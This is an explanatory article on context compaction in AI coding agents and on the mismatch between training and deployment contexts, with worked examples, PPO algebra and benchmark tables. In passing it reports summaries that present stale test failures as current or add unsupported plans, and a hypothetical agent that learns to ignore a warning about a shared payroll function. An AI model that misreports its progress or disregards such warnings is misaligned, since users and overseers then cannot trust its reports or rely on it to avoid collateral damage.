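# Context compaction in long-running AI agents: matching what they are trained on to what they see in use

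## What does a long-running agent see after its history is compacted?

Context compaction replaces part of an AI agent's record of its work with something shorter, usually a summary, so that the agent can continue once the record becomes too long for its language model. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools such as a command line, a file editor or a search engine. These agents work on software and research tasks for a hundred steps or more. After compaction, the model chooses its next step from the shortened record alone.

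### Why histories outgrow the window

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual rule of thumb, given in beperron's newsletter article *The context window*, is that a token is about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. According to *Context windows*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, everything in a request counts toward the limit: the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the messages, the results of tool calls and the definitions of the tools. The model's output also counts, including its reasoning. As of October 2026, the newer Claude models have a window of one million tokens and the older ones 200,000.

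The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it, the harness, has to supply the record again at every step. The basic loop goes like this: the model produces an action, the harness carries it out and collects the result (an observation), and both go onto the end of the record. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write the record before step t as

hₜ = (I, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

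where I stands for the system prompt and the task instruction, each a for an action and each o for an observation. This is the full history, or h for short. The policy, π, is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In the plain loop the next action is a random draw from π(· | hₜ), the probabilities of all possible outputs given that history.

This loop never removes anything from the agent's history. In the search experiments of Jiang and colleagues, one call to the document tool can return 4,096 tokens, so eight long documents are enough to fill the 32K limit they set. Their coding agents averaged between 142 and 180 tool calls per task, depending on the training. A larger window only postpones the problem. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect called "context rot", which is a reason to shorten the history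 well before it reaches the limit.

### The full history h and the working context c

The text that the model actually gets when it chooses its next action is its working context, c. The harness builds it from the full history by some rule f:

c = f(h)

In the plain loop, f returns the full history h unchanged, so the working context c equals h. With compaction, f returns something shorter. h includes everything the agent wrote, including its own summaries, so a summary written at step 40 is already part of h when f puts it into c at step 41. When a separate model writes the summaries, f involves a random draw, so the same h can produce different working contexts.

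The full history often survives outside the model. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers most of the rules below. UK AISI's *Compaction* notes that they affect only the model's input, while the agent keeps all messages in its core history. A person can therefore open the log and read step 12 even though the model no longer can.

The simplest f is a sliding window, which keeps the newest material and discards the oldest. Inspect's version, trimming, keeps the system and input messages and by default 80% of the rest of the conversation. A sliding window discards early discoveries first, however useful they are. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) tested this method on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated applications, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The agent solved 84.1% of tasks with its full history, 76.8%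 with summaries and 53.2% with a sliding window. With the window, success fell only slightly on the easiest tasks, from 97.7% to 95.9%, but on the hardest it fell from 69.8% to 18.5%. Input in the window runs peaked at about 7,000 tokens on average, a very tight limit, so these results are weak evidence about agents with hundreds of thousands of tokens to spare.

A more selective rule clears old tool results, on the theory that the model no longer needs file listings or pages of search hits after acting on them. Under the defaults in Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts at 100,000 input tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each older result with a placeholder. The tool calls themselves stay, so the agent can still see that it opened a file, but not what was in it.

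Harnesses can also drop past reasoning, the text that many models write before they act. By default, Anthropic's interface strips reasoning from earlier turns for older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and keeps it for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models. So a developer who switches models can change f without editing the harness.

Most of the research on training concerns another form, a summary plus recent turns. Near the context limit, the harness appends an instruction to write a summary, then builds a new context from the standing instructions, the summary and the last few turns word for word. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) keep two turns in *CompactionRL*, Jiang and colleagues keep one, and the version in Anthropic's client-side developer kit keeps none. In the kit's example, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to a summary of two or three thousand. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*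 describes ways to keep recent turns verbatim in the newer server-side versions, where the developer can either request a summary or set a token threshold that triggers one. OpenAI's service instead returns an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward, which its documentation describes as opaque and not intended for human interpretation.

Finally, the agent can keep a memory file. As the context limit approaches, the harness sends a warning, and the model can write decisions, file paths and findings to a file outside its context. That material comes back into c only if the agent later calls a tool to read it, so c depends on what the agent chooses to write and what it chooses to read. Harnesses also combine these forms. Inspect, for example, turns the memory warning on by default for its trimming, clearing and summary rules.

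### A worked example with 64,000 tokens

This example is invented, but its rules come from the published methods. A coding agent has a budget of 64,000 tokens. The user wants an invoice importer to accept two-digit years and adds that the database layout must not change. The system prompt and tool definitions take 3,000 tokens, the task takes 500, and each turn (one action with its result) takes about 1,200. As in Li and colleagues' set-up, compaction starts when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain. Because the turns are short, at least 9,000 tokens are still free then, which leaves plenty of room for a summary of one or two thousand tokens.

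After turn 42, the context holds 53,900 tokens and 10,100 remain. The harness then appends its summary request. Li and colleagues' template has nine headings, including the user's request, files examined or changed, errors and how the agent handled them, pending tasks, and current work. The model writes a 1,600-token summary, and the harness rebuilds the context.

| Part of the working context | Tokens before | Tokens after |
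|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Task instruction | 500 | 500 |
| Turns 1–40 | 48,000 | none |
| Summary of turns 1–40 | none | 1,600 |
| Turns 41–42, word for word | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Total | 53,900 | 7,500 |

The example keeps the task instruction verbatim, as Jiang and colleagues do. Li and colleagues instead define the rebuilt context as the system prompt, the summary and the recent turns, so the summary has to include the user's request.

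Suppose at turn 7 the agent read a comment warning that a nightly payroll job uses the same date function. At turn 15 it tried a library parser, which crashed with a long error message. The summary contains the line "library parser failed, reverted" and nothing about payroll. At turn 43 the next action can depend on the instructions, that line and the exact text of turns 41 and 42, but not on the error message or the payroll comment. If two histories h and h′ compact to the same context, so that f(h) = f(h′), then π(· | f(h)) = π(· | f(h′)). A history in which the payroll job never existed, but which compacted to the same context, would therefore lead to the same action probabilities.

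The agent can recover some of what it lost. The edited files and the comment are still on disk, and the agent can read them again if something in c prompts it to look. But its reasons for rejecting an approach, or the output of a test that fails one time in twenty, may be gone for good.

A second compaction comes after turn 81 if the turns stay the same length. The model summarizes its current working context, which consists of the instructions, the first summary and turns 41 to 81. The harness then keeps only the instructions, the new summary and turns 80 and 81, so turns 1 to 40 survive only as a summary of a summary. The payroll comment can't appear in the new summary unless the agent has come across it again. UK AISI's Inspect instead detects the existing summary and summarizes only what came after it.

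A summary can also present outdated information as current. Li and colleagues describe a run in which the summary gave an old database failure as the current test status, although a later test had passed. The agent went on debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. When the researchers kept the agent the same and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

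Besides recording past work, summaries also contain decisions and plans. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 request decisions or next steps. In the summaries of one such system, they estimate that 67.7% of the open to-do items had no source in any tool result or earlier summary (an upper bound, since their automatic judge errs toward "no source"). Only about a fifth of the unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary, but each summary added about four new ones.

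### The training terms

What the model does with a given c depends on its training, and a handful of terms recur in every account of it.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples, each pairing a context with an output to imitate. The update raises the probability of that output, token by token, given the context. The examples often come from another model. For instance, Li and colleagues prepared the open model GLM-4.5-Air by fine-tuning it on runs from GLM-4.7.

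In reinforcement learning from a final reward, the model attempts a task, and the complete record of an attempt is called a rollout. A check at the end gives the rollout a score R, such as 1 if the software tests pass and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to raise the average R. Compaction divides a rollout into segments, which are the stretches of work between compactions and the writing of each summary. All segments share the same R, so R alone does not identify which of 81 turns or two summaries deserves the credit.

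Data are on-policy when the current policy produced them under the conditions in which it acts. Rollouts become less on-policy as they wait, because the policy keeps changing. Li and colleagues use one rollout per task partly to shorten the wait. For compaction, the conditions matter just as much, because a policy may have written every token of its training data without ever working from the kind of context it will meet in use.

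An advantage estimates how much better an output turned out than expected, and it sets the direction and size of the update. One common method takes several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in a failed one gets about −0.58. The alternative is a critic, a second model that predicts the reward from the current context.

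The probability ratio compares the policy under training with the policy that sampled the data:

ρ = π_new(y | c) / π_old(y | c)

If an output y had probability 0.20 when the model sampled it and has probability 0.25 now, the ratio ρ of the new probability to the old is 1.25. Training algorithms use this ratio to correct for stale data and to limit the size of each update. Jiang and colleagues set the limits at 0.80 and 1.28, beyond which moving the ratio further in the favoured direction doesn't improve the training objective. The ratio measures a change in the policy only if both probabilities are computed with the same context c.

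KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs v, and the result is zero when the two distributions are equal. Suppose the agent would rerun the tests with probability 0.9 and edit a file with probability 0.1 if it had its full history, but after compaction would do each with probability 0.5. The divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the compacted behaviour from the full-history behaviour is 0.51, and in the opposite direction it is 0.37.

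### The central question

The model acts on the working context c that the harness gives it, and its training determines how it responds. A context mismatch arises when training updates an output in one context, but the model produces that output in a different context in use. For example, an agent may learn on its full history h and then have to act on the compacted version f(h), or learn under one compaction method f and then work under another. Some developers already train with compaction switched on, and Li and colleagues report that their method was used in training the open model GLM-5.2. The central question is whether an agent has to learn on the same working contexts it will meet in use. If it does, it also matters how much a mismatch reduces reliability, and how the people who train and oversee such agents can remove or at least detect it.

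## How can the context in training differ from the context in use?

A trainer, like a harness, has to put some text before an output to compute anything about it. The harness uses the working context c = f(h). The trainer may use the same text, the full history h, or text the model never saw. Sometimes the difference comes from a developer's settings, and the agent learns correctly under one set of conditions but works under another. The training software can also cause a difference if it records what the agent did and then puts the wrong text before it. Such a fault makes the update wrong even for the conditions of the training run itself.

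### Where the contexts come apart

The simplest mismatch occurs when an agent trains on full histories but later works from compacted ones. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on repairs of about thirty turns, which fit in the context window. A user then gives it the invoice importer from the earlier example, where compaction starts after turn 42. In training, the agent never had to write a summary or continue from one.

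A model trained with compaction enabled may still rarely see a compacted context. In *FrogNano* (2026), an account of training a small coding agent, compaction fired in 87% of rollouts with a window of 16,384 tokens, in 51% with 32,768 and in only 4% with 65,536, so almost every rollout with the largest window was a full history. The researchers also ran into a configuration error that disables compaction altogether. If the trigger is above the hard limit on context length, generation fails before compaction can start. The software's configuration check doesn't catch this, so a developer would still record the run as training with compaction.

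A model can also be trained with compaction but used without it. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation of CompactionRL, whose gains don't consistently carry over to use in a single context window.

An agent may also compact its context in both training and use, but in different ways. Li and colleagues trained with budgets of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens and allowed at most three compactions per rollout, so a job that needs ten would take the agent well outside its training. The trigger for compaction can also differ. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the model calls a tool when it decides to compact, and the final reward trains that decision together with the coding. A harness with a fixed token threshold would take that decision away from the model and might compact halfway through a debugging step. Developers who release a model can't control which harness people run it in. In *Agent World Model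 in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used six harnesses to check their synthetic computer tasks but trained their own models in only one of them.

Even with fixed settings, the contexts shift during training if the policy writes its own summaries, because the policy keeps changing. In Li and colleagues' runs, summaries grew longer and more detailed when training included the summary tokens, and shorter when it left them out. This shift is a problem because updates use contexts that an older version of the policy produced. The usual probability ratio corrects for the change in the next output given a context, but not for the change in how likely that context is. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FoldAct* that the shift also violates a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, that observations come from a fixed distribution independent of the policy. As stated, this claim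 is too strong, because the standard theory allows an agent's actions to affect what it observes, as when it opens a different file and sees different text at the next step.

Another mismatch arises when the agent acts with compaction but the trainer then rebuilds its context wrongly. Without compaction, each context is the beginning of the next one, so the final record contains them all, and the trainer can efficiently score every action in a single pass through the model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that many training frameworks work this way, although agents in use often see a truncated history. With compaction, a context that starts from a summary doesn't extend the one before it. If the trainer still joins all 81 turns of the invoice task into one sequence, it scores the action at turn 43 with the payroll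 comment in view, even though the model didn't have that comment when it acted.

A summary needs particular care because it appears twice, first as the policy's output and then as input that the harness inserts into the next context. *QwenGyre* (2026), a framework for training agents on very long tasks, trains the model to produce only the first copy. Training it to produce the second as well would teach it to write its own summaries into the user's messages.

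Contexts can also change by accident when the harness and model exchange text instead of tokens. In an example from NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, the model writes "Skinny" as two tokens and the next request encodes it as one. A tool call can also come back with different line breaks. NVIDIA fixes both problems by reusing the original tokens. It offers no fix for histories that a harness summarizes or truncates, and calls their handling in training an open research question. That understates the field's progress, since Li and colleagues and *AutoCompact* both train on compacted runs segment by segment. But developers can't assume that a standard toolkit handles compaction.

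Lastly, the training history may come from another model, or someone may have edited it. Suppose a teacher model makes a mistake and corrects it, and a filter then deletes the failed attempt to save tokens. The student learns to jump to the right answer with nothing in its context to support the jump. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports failed attempts at fine-tuning on shortened traces and offers this only as an explanation consistent with the failures. *Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) notes that shortened traces are also fixed in advance and may differ from what the student later generates. The student's early errors can then compound. Both papers study written reasoning, so they apply only indirectly to agents with tools.

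### A numerical problem with the same name

Most papers with "training-inference mismatch" in the title are about numerical differences between programs, not differences in context. Reinforcement learning systems usually run a fast program to sample outputs and another to compute the updates. The two programs round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the weights and preceding text are the same. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the difference is small on average but can reach 1.0 in extreme cases, where one program gives a token a probability of about 1 and the other gives it about 0.

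*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) distinguishes this numerical discrepancy from policy lag, which appears when the sampling program still runs old weights. A small model trained on an arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps reached 46.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 26.4% with a low-precision sampler and no correction, and 0.2% with a sampler that kept its initial weights throughout.

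Context mismatch would remain even if both programs computed with perfect precision and had identical weights, because they would still receive different text. Numerical remedies don't fix it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its correction ratio adjusts the next-token probabilities given the observed preceding text, but not the distribution of that text. Context mismatch and numerical mismatch overlap in one case, "Skinny", which Li, Zhou and Lan include in their list of infrastructure faults, though they don't include compaction.

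### The correct update and the wrong one

Write θ for the model's weights and J for the average final reward. Consider a rollout in which the agent received context cₜ at step t and drew action aₜ. The probability of the whole rollout is a product. It contains a factor π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) for every action, and further factors for whatever the policy doesn't control, such as tool results or the summaries of a separate model. A summary that the policy writes itself counts as one more action. Only the π_θ factors depend on θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the other factors drop out, and the gradient of the average reward is

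∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) ]

where E is the average over rollouts and Aₜ is the advantage. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, gives the general version, with a "state" in place of cₜ. The term ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) is the direction in which to change the weights so that aₜ becomes more likely in the context cₜ. The full history matters here only through its effect on c.

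A trainer that feeds in the full history computes this instead:

E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Suppose that at turn 43 the agent changes the shared date function without checking what else uses it. Its context contains no warning, the tests pass, and the rollout gets a reward of 1. The correct update makes this action more likely in a context without a warning. The wrong update makes it more likely right after a comment saying that the payroll job depends on the function, which teaches the agent to ignore warnings.

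There is also a bias that has nothing to do with which actions are good. If every action in a situation has the same advantage, a correct trainer makes no change on average, since the pushes for and against each action cancel out. They stop cancelling when the actions come from π(· | c) and the gradients from π(· | h). Li, Zhou and Lan derive the remainder, known as the drift, for numerical mismatch, but the algebra holds for any two distributions. With ā for the average advantage, the drift at one step is

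−ā ∇ KL( π(· | c) ‖ π_θ(· | h) )

with the first distribution held fixed. Where results are better than expected, the drift pulls the model's full-history behaviour towards its compacted behaviour. Where they are worse, it pushes the two apart.

The agent from the KL example shows how large this effect is. It reruns the tests with probability 0.9 given its full history and 0.5 after compaction, and otherwise edits a file. Suppose one number in the model, a logit, controls its full-history preference for rerunning. Each rerun with advantage +1 pushes the logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and each edit with advantage +1 pushes it down by 0.9. If the actions are sampled with the full-history probabilities, the average push is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If they are sampled with the compacted probabilities, it is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.4. Training therefore makes the model less likely to rerun the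 tests when it has its full history, although both actions were equally good.

### What clipping does with the wrong ratio

Many systems, including that of Li and colleagues, use a method called Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. For each token it maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ρ is the probability ratio, clip forces it into the given range, and ε is typically 0.2. While the clipped term isn't the smaller one, the gradient is ρA ∇ log π, so the ratio acts as a weight on the update. Before any learning on a batch, the old and new policies are the same, and every ratio should be 1.

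Suppose the agent samples a single-token action that has probability 0.40 in its working context. The trainer computes the probability of the same action given the full history, then divides it by the recorded 0.40. "Good" means an advantage of +1 and "bad" means an advantage of −1.

| Trainer's context | Trainer's probability | Ratio before learning | Weight if good | Weight if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
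| c (correct) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| h, action less likely | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| h, action more likely | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

At a ratio of 0.25, the good action gets a quarter of its proper weight. For the bad action, PPO compares −0.25 with −0.80 and takes the smaller value, −0.80, which is a constant and so has zero gradient. The bad action therefore gets no update, as if training had already suppressed it enough, even though training hasn't touched it. At a ratio of 1.5, the good action gets no update, as if training had already reinforced it enough, while the bad one is pushed down 1.5 times as hard as it should be. All of these updates also point in the direction for h, so even those with a sensible weight change the wrong thing.

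Clipping also no longer limits the update correctly. The allowed range is now 0.8 to 1.2 times the compacted probability, so repeated steps on this batch can raise the good action's full-history probability from 0.10 to 0.48 before clipping takes effect. A correct range around 0.10 would have ended at 0.12.

Real actions have many tokens, and some methods multiply the per-token ratios across the whole sequence. In an example from Li's account of verl, an average ratio of 1.1 per token multiplies to about 2.6 over ten tokens and about 13,780 over a hundred. A modest shift in the ratios caused by a wrong context could therefore determine whether such a method keeps or rejects a long output.

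Ratios don't fix this mismatch, even though they exist to correct for data from a different distribution. With weights for the whole rollout and no clipping, the full-history trainer would get a valid estimate of how to improve an agent that acts on full histories, but the agent in use will act on compacted ones.

### The silent case

In the table, a ratio of 0.25 before any learning is at least a visible symptom. Often it never appears, because the trainer doesn't use the recorded probability as the old one. The training library verl has a mode in which the trainer recomputes the old probabilities itself at the start of each epoch, which has legitimate uses with stale data. If it feeds in h both times, then

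ρ = π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h) = 0.10 / 0.10 = 1

The ratio is 1, PPO clips nothing, and the measured KL divergence between old and new policy is zero, so the run looks exactly like healthy on-policy training. But every update now has its full weight and still uses ∇ log π(a | h), so the error in direction is as large as before. Supervised fine-tuning also gives no sign of the problem, because it involves no ratio, and the loss can fall steadily on contexts the agent will never see in use.

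Comparing the trainer's probability with the one the sampler recorded can still expose the fault, if the system has kept the sampler's probabilities. Here the ratio is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. According to verl's *Rollout Correction*, wrongly assuming that the two probabilities agree is a critical implementation mistake that leads to training collapse. That document is about numerical differences, but the same comparison also catches a wrong context. *MemoryWalker* (2026) reports that the gap between the two probabilities widens on batches with many compactions.

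A developer can misread the gap, however. In verl, the software can use the 0.25 as a correction weight and simply carry on training at a quarter of the strength. The 1.5 would also pass, since a common cap on such weights is 2. The symptom disappears into a correction meant for rounding errors. A third calculation, the trainer's probability under the recorded context c, separates the causes:

log [π_old(a | h) / q(a | c)] = log [π_old(a | h) / π_old(a | c)] + log [π_old(a | c) / q(a | c)]

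Here q is the sampler's probability. The first term on the right is the effect of the wrong context, and the second is the effect of numerics and stale weights. If the trainer computes a probability of 0.41 for the action under c, the terms are −1.41 and +0.02, so almost the whole gap comes from the context. This test needs the exact tokens of c, and a system that stores only the full history may be unable to reconstruct them.

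### When training on the wrong context still helps

None of this means that full-history training is useless to an agent that compacts. The same weights produce π(· | h) and π(· | c), so a change to one usually changes the other. After a small step of size η on the full-history term, the probability of the action in the compacted context changes by roughly

Δ log π(a | c) ≈ η A ∇ log π(a | h) · ∇ log π(a | c)

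The dot denotes the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. A good action then also becomes more likely given the compacted context, even though the trainer never used it.

Skills learned from full histories could plausibly carry over to compacted contexts when they depend on material both share, such as the task instruction and the last few turns. An agent that learns to write valid tool calls, or to run the tests after an edit, probably keeps the habit when a summary replaces turns 1 to 40. Carryover is much less plausible when the right action depends on a detail that compaction removes. Full-history training can teach the agent to check the payroll job whenever it has read the warning, but that won't help at turn 43 if compaction has removed the warning. It also gives the agent no practice in writing summaries or in noticing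 that one has left something out.

Results so far are mixed. Li and colleagues trained two models without compaction and then switched it on for testing. The larger model did better than it had before training, and the smaller one did worse. In Wang, Xu and colleagues' experiments, the performance of an agent trained on full histories barely dropped when the researchers truncated them.

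## How much performance does the mismatch cost?

A coding agent that uses compaction but was trained without it scores roughly four to eight percentage points lower on SWE-bench Verified than one trained with it, and about three to eight points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Both estimates come from Li and colleagues, who varied compaction in training and in use separately. Unfamiliar contexts explain only part of the difference, because an agent trained with compaction has also practised writing summaries and has had up to four times as many tokens per attempt.

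Isolating the effect of the mismatch requires training one agent with compaction and one without, then testing each with compaction on and off. Most papers train and test each agent in a single setting, so their results can't show whether an agent does poorly because it wasn't trained on summaries or because the summaries are bad.

### Two coding agents tested both ways

Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) with a 64,000-token window and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion) with an 80,000-token window. They tested both on 200 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks and on all of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores are percentages of tasks solved on a single attempt, averaged over three runs. Those marked † come from an earlier version of the paper, which averaged two runs. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

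| Model and training | SWE-bench, compaction off | SWE-bench, compaction on | Terminal-Bench, compaction off | Terminal-Bench, compaction on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before RL | 47.5† | 50.5 | 14.6† | 13.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, RL without compaction | 52.5 | 48.2 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, RL with compaction | 43.7† | 56.0 | 16.9† | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before RL | 57.8† | 59.8 | 17.9† | 21.3 |
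| GLM-4.5-Air, RL without compaction | 58.3 | 62.5 | 20.2 | 23.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, RL with compaction | 59.1 | 66.4 | 21.4† | 26.2 |

After RL without compaction, turning compaction on lowered the score of the smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. Before RL, turning it on had raised the model's SWE-bench Verified score by 3.0 points and lowered its Terminal-Bench score by 1.1. Training without compaction therefore made the effect of turning it on about 7 points worse on SWE-bench Verified and about 3 points worse on Terminal-Bench. The same training did not harm GLM-4.5-Air's use of compaction, which raised its scores on the two benchmarks by 2.0 and 3.4 points before RL and by 4.2 and 3.4 points afterward.

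The drop in the smaller model's scores is odd, because the harness does the same thing with or without compaction until fewer than 10,240 tokens remain. After that, an agent without compaction has only a few steps left, while an agent with compaction can go on for up to three more windows. A bad summary can waste those extra windows, but this doesn't lower the score if the run would have failed anyway. Turning compaction on can only lower the score in runs that would have succeeded in the last 10,240 tokens, or runs in which the benchmark would have credited unfinished work that the agent later spoils. Chance may also explain part of the drop. In the earlier version of the paper, the drop on SWE-bench Verified was only 2.0 points, and the drop on Terminal-Bench amounts to four tasks out of 89.

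It is unknown why the two models' results differ. GLM-4.5-Air is larger, has a bigger window, and had learned from a stronger model's runs before RL began, and no experiment varies these one at a time. The earlier version also tested both models without compaction in windows twice the size. In those tests, RL without compaction lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 53.5 to 48.5 on SWE-bench Verified and from 16.9 to 12.4 on Terminal-Bench, so the smaller model also got worse at using extra room when nothing was compacted. GLM-4.5-Air improved slightly, from 59.5 to 61.8 and from 20.8 to 21.1. The smaller model may therefore have learned habits that suit short runs, rather than having a particular problem with summaries.

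### Longer histories or compacted ones?

If short training runs are to blame, training with a longer window should help even without compaction. Li and colleagues tried this with windows of 160,000 tokens for GLM-4.5-Air and 128,000 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The next table gives the earlier version's scores from tests with compaction, in the usual windows of 80,000 and 64,000 tokens.

| Training | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench |
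|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, usual window | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.0 | 12.4 |
| Plain, double window | 64.5 | 23.0 | 52.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction | 66.8 | 24.5 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, doubling the plain window closed about half the gap for both models. On Terminal-Bench, the smaller model did better after training in a long plain window than after training with compaction. The long-trained GLM-4.5-Air scored 64.0 in its 160,000-token window and 64.5 in a smaller window with compaction, so working in contexts it had never trained on did not lower its score. A sizeable part of the four-to-eight-point gap therefore comes from short training attempts.

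Another variant separates practice with compacted contexts from practice in writing summaries. It turns compaction on during training but doesn't update the model on its summary tokens. In the earlier version's results, this variant beat plain training in the usual window on SWE-bench Verified, by 2.0 points for GLM-4.5-Air and 6.5 for GLM-4.7-Flash. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 2.1 points lower than plain training for GLM-4.5-Air and the same for GLM-4.7-Flash.

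The averages also understate how much the mismatch hurts performance on long tasks, because many tasks end before compaction starts and the mismatch can't affect those. When Li and colleagues compared the summaries of an agent trained with compaction and one trained without, at least one of the two had compacted on only 79 of the 200 tasks. A difference of 3.9 points over 200 tasks, like GLM-4.5-Air's, would be about 10 points on 79 tasks if it all came from them. On the tasks where both agents compacted, the agent trained with compaction solved 38.10% and the other 28.57%. That gap is similar, but the sample may be small, since the percentages match 8 and 6 successes out of 21 tasks, or a small multiple of those numbers.

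The summaries differed less in quality. A Claude Opus 5 judge gave them 3.52 out of 5 after training with compaction and 3.30 after training without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.02 to 0.42. The share of very poor summaries, those scoring 0 to 2, was 11.9% with compaction training and 22.2% without it.

### When an agent trained on short contexts gets long ones

A model trained with compaction can also do worse without it. GLM-4.5-Air, which was trained this way, scored 66.4 on SWE-bench Verified when it could compact and 61.8 in a plain window of 160,000 tokens. Before RL, it scored about the same both ways (59.8 and 59.5), so the long window itself doesn't explain the gap.

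Unequal token budgets complicate this comparison. With three compactions, the agent can fill four windows of 80,000 tokens, or 320,000 in total, twice what the plain window holds. However, Li and colleagues also tested the agent with at most one compaction, which allows two windows, or about 160,000 tokens. It scored 65.3, so at roughly equal budgets it still did 3.5 points better in the kind of context it had trained on.

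The low scores with compaction off in the ordinary window have a different cause. After training with compaction, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 43.7 in this setting, down from 47.5 before RL. The agent's context looks just like the contexts it trained on until the window is nearly full, but Li and colleagues point out that more of these runs exceed the limit. The agent has learned to pace its work as if another window will follow, and with compaction off, none does.

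The sharpest performance drop of this kind comes from keeping only the most recent turns, a simpler rule than summarization. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues trained agents in simulated applications for at most 20 turns per attempt, with only the last three turns in view. When choosing its action at turn 10, for example, the agent sees the observations from turns 8 to 10 and its own actions from turns 8 and 9.

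Their "history-aware" training splits each rollout into one sub-trajectory per action, in which the action follows only the truncated history the agent had when choosing it. This gives the correct update from the previous section. The researchers then tested every combination of full and truncated history in training and in use, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used three benchmarks, BFCLv3 for function calls, τ²-bench for customer-service conversations, and MCP-Universe for tasks on real tool servers.

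| History in training | History in use | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | Truncated | 64.50 | 22.57 | 6.70 |
| Truncated | Full | 61.85 | 9.35 | 5.03 |
| Full | Full | 55.35 | 15.92 | 6.15 |
| Full | Truncated | 56.80 | 16.10 | 6.15 |

The agent trained on truncated histories lost more than half its τ²-bench score when given full ones, falling well below the untrained model's 15.83. It lost much less on BFCLv3, plausibly because many of those tests take a single turn and have no history to truncate. The MCP-Universe scores are weak evidence because they correspond to between 9 and 12 solved tasks out of 179.

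The agent trained on full histories barely changed when the researchers truncated them, but this is weak evidence that full-history training is robust, because the training had added almost nothing to the untrained model's scores of 54.92, 15.83 and 6.15 on the three benchmarks. When both agents are used with truncation, the one trained with it leads the one trained on full histories by 7.7 points on BFCLv3 and 6.5 on τ²-bench, but part of that lead may come from whatever made full-history training fail in this set-up. The researchers ran the crossed test only on the 4-billion-parameter model. Truncation gives the agent no extra turns, so, unlike in the coding experiments, a larger budget can't explain the differences.

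### Partly crossed experiments

*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest relevant test set, with about 4,700 questions on whole books. Its agent, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, searches a book through a window of at most 20,000 tokens and saves notes as it goes. When the window fills, the notes replace the earlier history. The agent learned to work this way through fine-tuning and then RL, but in tests it used a close variant called context folding, which also keeps the turns since the last note.

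Folding raised the untrained model's accuracy from 29.6% to 32.6% and the trained agent's from 58.6% to 66.9%. Training therefore increased the benefit of compaction from 3.0 points to 8.3. With thousands of questions, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the difference arises because the untrained model rarely fills its context window, so it benefits less from a new one.

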